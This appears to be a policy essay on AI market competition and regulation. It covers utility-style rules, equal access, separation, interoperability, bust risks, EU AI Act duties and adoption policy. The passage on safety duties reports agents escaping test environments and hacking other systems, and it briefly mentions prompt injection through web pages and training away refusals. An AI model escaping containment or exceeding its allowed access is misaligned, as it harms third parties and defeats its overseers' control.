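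Governments have become more wary of slowing AI. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's UK business as they pressed regulators to support growth. The US Justice Department declined to comment on the Hugging Face deal, but said it would keep prioritising "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. The department's investigation of Nvidia has nevertheless continued under administrations of both parties.

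### A request to coordinate on safety

In 2026 some AI companies asked for more freedom from antitrust law so that they could agree to slow development for the sake of safety without being accused of running a cartel. The legal risk is real, because American law treats agreements between competitors to limit what they sell with great suspicion. If the leading developers all agreed to wait six months before releasing their next models, each could keep selling its current one without being overtaken, and would benefit whether or not the delay improved safety.

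Accounts differ on how much they asked for. The Associated Press reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sought a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. "Moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their lead. Chatbot subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement.

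Most of the experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could generally share technical information about threats without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not use the exchange to discuss prices or business plans. Similar guidance could cover test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour by models. It would not cover an agreement on release dates, the measure that would slow development and that most resembles a cartel. Companies can still lobby together for a law that sets the pace for everyone, in which case elected officials, rather than the market leaders, would decide how long the wait should be.

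## Proposals to regulate foundation models like earlier technologies

Legislatures can write rules for a whole industry in advance, as American lawmakers did for railways, electricity and telephones, whereas competition authorities deal with one company at a time, often years after the conduct began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that foundation models share enough features with electric infrastructure to justify the same kind of regulation.

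### Which businesses the law treated as utilities

American law has treated a surprising range of businesses as utilities. Besides power and telephone companies, Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, lists grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers had no fixed checklist. They looked for a family resemblance to businesses they already regulated, and Sitaraman picks out three common features:

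- Customers use the business as a means to something else, such as getting grain to market.
- It sells a service rather than a good. Customers cannot trade a service among themselves, which gives the provider power over them.
- Something limits competition. It may be a natural monopoly or oligopoly, network effects, high switching costs, or a need for firms to connect with each other, as postal services do.

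Lawmakers also had several goals, including reliable service, fair prices and access for everyone. Many of the rules protected businesses from other businesses, such as shippers from railways.

Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, thinks that chips, cloud computing and foundation models all have the features of a utility. Cloud computing fits best because it is both a service and an input to other products, three companies take 63% of the revenue, and customers find it hard to leave. Chips are goods, so a buyer can resell them or rent them out, which limits Nvidia's power over customers once supply is plentiful. A model that customers use through an interface is a service, but an open-weight model is closer to a good. Most applications are final products, although a search engine can also be how other products reach people.

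The test for what counts as a utility is so flexible that few products clearly fail it. Steel and office software are also inputs with few suppliers, but American law regulates neither as a utility. Calling foundation models utilities therefore does little to settle how to regulate them, and each tool of utility law needs its own justification.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) made an early case for using these tools on AI. They argue that parts of the supply chain are highly concentrated, partly because of the technology itself. A short version from Vanderbilt University (2023) recommends separation of layers, equal treatment and interoperability. The table applies the main tools of utility law to each layer.

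| Tool | Chips | Cloud computing | Foundation models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Fair sharing of scarce chips | Same terms for rival model developers | Same terms for rival applications | Useful where an application controls distribution |
| Duty to serve | Impossible to meet in a shortage | Workable with spare capacity | Conflicts with cautious releases | Seldom needed |
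| Price control | Could lengthen queues | Possible for standard computing | No stable product to price | No stable product to price |
| Separation | From models | From models | From applications, but hard to define | From models, with the same difficulty |
| Public provision | Very expensive | Public cloud | Public models | Tools for public agencies |

### Equal treatment and the duty to serve

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a version of net neutrality for foundation models. A developer that sells access to its model would have to give similar customers, including its own applications, the same access, speed, price and quality. It could still refuse criminals and block uses that create fraud or security risks. It could also charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unfairly.

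Their main example is Windsurf, a programming tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off access to some Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some Windsurf users left for competitors, including Anthropic's own Claude Code.

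The episode is good evidence that a supplier can suddenly harm a company that depends on it, but weaker evidence that the supplier has lasting power. Windsurf could offer other developers' models, the sale to OpenAI fell through, and by January 2026 Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cut-off. But OpenAI might have used Windsurf's access to study Claude, so a court would have to decide whether a company about to join OpenAI was in a similar position to an independent one.

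Anthropic also said that it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. If customers want 150 units of computing and a developer has 100, equal rationing would give each customer, including the developer's own applications, two thirds of what it asked for. Customers would soon learn to ask for more than they need. An electric utility can accept a duty to serve because its regulator lets it charge customers enough to build more capacity, but a model developer has no such guarantee. A duty to serve everyone would also stop a developer from trying a potentially dangerous model with a few vetted customers first.

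Requiring a developer to charge all applications the same price for its model may not be enough to protect rivals to the developer's own applications. Suppose a developer charges every programming tool $20 per user a month for a model that costs $8 to run, and each tool has $6 of other costs. An outside tool must charge at least $26 to break even. The developer can charge $25 for its own tool and still make $11, because the $20 is a payment from one of its departments to another. A regulator could require the developer to charge at least $26 for its own tool, but many developers sell their tools as part of a wider subscription, so the tools have no separate price.

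In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) also propose forbidding developers from using customers' data to copy those customers' products. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules.

### Price control, separation and public provision

Price control suits foundation models poorly. Suppose a commission caps the price of a capability at $20 per million tokens, and competition cuts the market price to $2 within a year. The cap then has no effect. A cap could matter for the newest model, which has few substitutes, but a commission that took a year to work out the costs might finish as the next model came out. The commission would also have to cap both access and usage fees, since a supplier can raise one when a regulator limits the other. Ramzanali's list of rules for chips, cloud computing and models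 includes equal treatment and interoperability but no price caps.

Separation means barring a company from owning businesses in more than one layer. *It's time for the government to regulate AI. Here's how* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2024) compares it with the rule that keeps banks out of ordinary commerce, because a bank could use its control of credit to favour its own businesses. Ramzanali proposes a broad version, named after the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. Under this version, companies that make AI models or software could not own data centres, cloud services or chip designers. Google's parent would have to sell its cloud and chip businesses, Microsoft would have to give up Azure, and Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI developers.

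This would remove a cloud company's reason to favour its own models over its customers' models. It would also end deals in which a supplier invests in a developer that then buys from it. But under Ramzanali's rule, the AI companies designing their own chips would have to end those projects or spin them off. Google's chip business is probably large enough to survive on its own. A newer project might not survive, and Nvidia would then lose a potential competitor.

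The rule would not have helped Windsurf, because Anthropic could still own both Claude and Claude Code. Ramzanali accepts that splitting models from applications may be too difficult at present, because products built by a model's owner are central to innovation in the industry. Ramzanali cites IBM's 1969 decision to sell software separately from its machines, which helped create an independent software industry, as a precedent for separation. But IBM kept both businesses, so the precedent better supports a rule that makes companies sell their layers separately.

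Under public provision, a government runs some of the service itself. The Harvard Ash Center cites ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet, as a model for public AI. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of public AI programmes in nine countries and a proposal to use American defence-production law to acquire hardware for a public cloud. A public cloud could serve university researchers and small developers without matching the spending of the largest companies, five of which expected to spend about $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. But the government would have to keep replacing the chips. ARPANET is also a limited model, because nobody was selling anything like it at the time, whereas a public cloud would compete with several private ones.

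### Rivalry, speed and capture

The usual objection to utility regulation is that foundation models are not a natural monopoly. The legal scholars Goldstein and Salib argue that rivals catch up too quickly for a natural monopoly to form and that user data matters less and less, according to *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, a summary by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised the American leaders by matching them with a fraction of their resources.

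An oligopoly or high switching costs can be enough to meet Sitaraman's test, even without a monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan add that a market with changing leaders can be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months. They think small leads quickly become lasting control. The record so far does not support this, because OpenAI has already lost its early lead among enterprise customers. Their claim could become true if the best models greatly speed up the development of their successors.

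AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* objects to judging a fast-changing industry by the number of firms in it, because companies innovate to change the market. This is a reasonable objection to breaking up firms because of their market shares, but a weaker one to a rule on how suppliers treat customers. Falling prices are also a weaker argument against such a rule, because a start-up that loses access in five days gains nothing from the low price other customers pay.

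Rules about conduct also stay useful longer than rules about products. Ramzanali and Rajan note that English courts have applied a duty like the one they propose to innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. The duty still applied when inns changed what they sold, because it concerned whom innkeepers turned away.

The risk that companies will capture their regulator is a harder objection to answer. One of the journalist Derek Thompson's interviewees says that American railway companies created modern political lobbying and largely bought Congress. Ramzanali wants a new federal agency for AI and digital markets, and the companies it regulated would have strong reasons to try to influence it. The most dangerous power to give such an agency would be the power to decide who may enter the market, because established firms could use it to keep out competitors. If injured customers could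 enforce equal treatment in court, companies would gain less by influencing the agency. But a lawsuit takes years, so a start-up in Windsurf's position would still need someone who could issue a temporary order within days.

### Interoperability on the internet pattern

Interoperability means that products from different companies can work together. The internet grew on shared technical standards and on rules that let anyone attach equipment or start a service, and applying that pattern to AI would require something different at each layer:

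- Many AI programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips. Ramzanali suggests requiring it to be interoperable, so that customers could switch chips more easily.
- Cloud customers need to move their data and programs. The EU's Data Act bans charges for switching from January 2027, though the Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024) warned that customers would still risk interruptions to their service.
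- Companies that build on models need common formats for sending requests and connecting a model to other software.
- Users of applications may want to take their history to another assistant, or send an agent to act for them on other companies' websites. Amazon has sued a start-up whose browser lets customers shop with an outside agent.

Some of this has happened without a law. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to data and tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it. But Wheeler warns in an earlier essay, summarised by PYMNTS, that technology companies use openness to grow and then close their systems. A legal duty would therefore matter most once a company no longer needed outsiders to grow.

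A shared format also removes only part of the cost of switching. Suppose a bank that changes models must spend $100,000 rewriting connections and $400,000 retesting the procedures that use the model. A perfect standard would save the bank the $100,000, a fifth of the total. The bank would still have to retest because two models can answer the same request differently, unlike electrical sockets, which all supply a lamp with the same current.

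The FCC's rules for data services relied on a distinction between carrying information and processing it. Kshirsagar explains in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that this distinction is hard to apply to models because much of an AI application's reasoning takes place inside the supplier's model, whereas Netflix ran its own programs on Amazon's servers. The boundary between renting out computers and developing models is clearer, so the internet's rules apply better to cloud computing than to models.

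Gahntz recommends interoperability and easier switching between clouds because they would help in most of the four futures for the AI market. These measures would do little harm if competition turned out to be strong, provided officials did not commit to a standard too early. European law already bars designated digital gatekeepers from favouring their own services in several ways, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the Commission has decided not to extend those rules to generative AI.

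### What a bust would leave behind

A fall in investment could change the market faster than any of these rules. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Construction peaked at nearly 5% of national output in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). Many companies could not pay their debts, and financiers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and combined them. Kshirsagar reports that by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two thirds of the country's track.

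For AI, the danger comes from the gap between investment and revenue. Ramzanali cites J. P. Morgan analysts who expected $5 trillion of investment over five years and thought that justifying it would take $650 billion of revenue a year. That is about six times the $110 billion of AI revenue that Azhar counted for the year to June 2026. If growth disappointed investors, developers that depend on new funding could fail to meet their computing commitments. The largest technology companies would then be the buyers with the most cash.

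Fortune notes that investors long considered the AI boom safer than the railway booms because the big cloud companies were paying for much of it out of profits. Those profits would also let them buy weaker rivals after a crash. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that these companies can absorb short-term losses and still come out ahead. But they have begun to borrow heavily too, so some of them might be unable to buy rivals.

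The railway comparison fits less closely than the warning suggests. Much of the consolidation took three decades and several busts, and bankers led a good deal of it. In the telecom bust after 2000, carriers merged, but the fibre they had laid stayed in use, and internet companies built on it. Kshirsagar argues that railways, power networks and fibre all brought lasting public benefits after their investors lost money, partly because the equipment lasted for decades.

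Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips may be useful for only one to three years. Suppose a data centre's chips cost $6 billion and its building and power supply cost $4 billion. A newcomer who buys it for almost nothing three years later saves up to $4 billion but still has to buy new chips. Ramzanali's proposal to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud would also require new chips. Buildings and grid connections are still valuable, especially where new connections take years. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also keep using it after its developer fails.

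Kshirsagar also expects AI suppliers to keep more of the gains than railways or power companies did. Railways could not see which farms were most profitable and rarely went into farming, whereas cloud companies can see which applications are growing and often sell similar ones. Kshirsagar's account of closed alliances, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, is out of date because the leading developers now work with several cloud companies.

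Merger law is weakest in a crisis, because a failing company can argue that it will close unless a dominant firm buys it. This is a good reason to set rules on equal treatment beforehand, since they would also bind any buyer.

### Safety duties on developers and on users

Competition rules do little to make a model safe, but the EU's AI Act puts some safety duties on developers. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built the models, explain the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties.

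The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". These providers must test for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

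operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, which exceeds the threshold. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on the same data takes a tenth as many operations and falls below it, even if distillation has made it nearly as capable. According to the Future of Life Institute, the French government lobbied for a threshold ten times higher, partly because the French developer Mistral was expected to reach the lower one within a year.

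Other rules apply to particular uses, as electrical codes apply to wiring and appliances. Rai's *TRAI & AI* (2026) discusses the draft guidelines on AI in telecommunications systems that India's telecom regulator published in October 2026. The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026) reports that India's finance minister wants more scrutiny for higher-risk uses. The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. American states introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that these cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems.

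Wide use is a reason to have both rules for developers and rules for particular uses. If 10,000 companies use a model that can be tricked by instructions hidden in a web page, the developer might be able to fix the flaw for $5 million, whereas separate defences costing each company $20,000 would total $200 million. But the developer cannot decide what error rate is acceptable for every use. An error in 1% of advertising drafts is a nuisance, while an error in 1% of 50,000 prescriptions would mean 500 patients get the wrong medicine or dose.

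Regulators of electricity could concentrate on wiring and appliances because the current was the same everywhere and did nothing by itself. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and with access to email and a bank account, it can do things that neither its developer nor its user expected.

A certificate is a less reliable guide to the later behaviour of an AI product than to that of an appliance. A toaster keeps the same function after it passes a laboratory test, but a user can give a customer-service model a completely different job, and anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals. The developer can also change a hosted model after a hospital has tested it. Somebody therefore has to repeat the tests when the model, its tools or its job changes.

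AI can cause harm before anyone sells it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Rules for hospitals or banks could not have covered this, because there was no customer yet. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI reported its incident, which involved Hugging Face, to the European regulator, but warns that similar incidents could go unreported because of gaps in the reporting duty. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

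Duties on developers also leave gaps. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall every copy or watch how people use it, so regulators also need rules on how such models are used.

### Policies to spread the technology

Governments can also try to get more out of AI by helping people adopt it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains a lasting economic advantage more from spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries than from leading in its invention. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan excelled in memory chips and consumer electronics, while American businesses made wider use of computers.

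A country can gain more from wide adoption of AI than from having slightly better models. If AI raises productivity by 5% at the firms that use it well, and those firms produce 20% of a country's output, the national gain is 1%. A country whose models add only 4.5% gains 1.8% if such firms produce 40% of its output. Ding's cases are few, though, and the United States also led in inventing computers, so it is hard to credit wide adoption alone. High rates of AI use would also not be enough if most firms used it only to draft emails.

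Ding emphasises broad technical education over developing a small group of elite researchers. Hospitals' experience with record software supports this, because it depended on having skilled workers nearby. The most useful training may be for nurses, accountants and managers who know the work and can redesign it, especially if agents take over more of the programming.

Public purchasing can help by paying for work that others can use, as military orders did in early microelectronics. A public hospital that adapts a model to its records could require the supplier to share the methods with other hospitals, which would otherwise pay for the same work again. But federal contracts could strengthen firms that are already dominant, according to a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper. Gahntz suggests attaching conditions on market structure to public spending on AI.

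Small firms may need advice more than cheap subscriptions. Suppose a firm with ten employees pays $3,600 a year for AI and spends 200 hours, worth $10,000, on reorganising its work. Subsidising half the subscription would cut the firm's first-year cost by 13%, while an adviser who halved the hours would cut it by 37%. The United States has long offered farmers this kind of help through its agricultural extension service. A subsidy could also mainly benefit the leading AI suppliers. According to a summary of a RAND paper by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a policy can backfire if it speeds up the whole market without giving extra help to those it was meant for.

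Existing rules can also slow adoption, for example by requiring a human to do a job that a machine could do safely. The International Center for Law & Economics wants American agencies to grant waivers, allow pilot projects and replace such rules with performance standards. It also wants Congress to override some state laws on how companies design AI. It cites as precedent a 2004 law on commercial space launches, which limited federal safety rules for passengers while the industry gained experience. The law required that passengers be told of the risks and accept them in writing. AI pilot projects would be easiest to defend where the people at risk can be informed and consent in the same way, as in a warehouse with trained staff, and much harder to defend on a public road.
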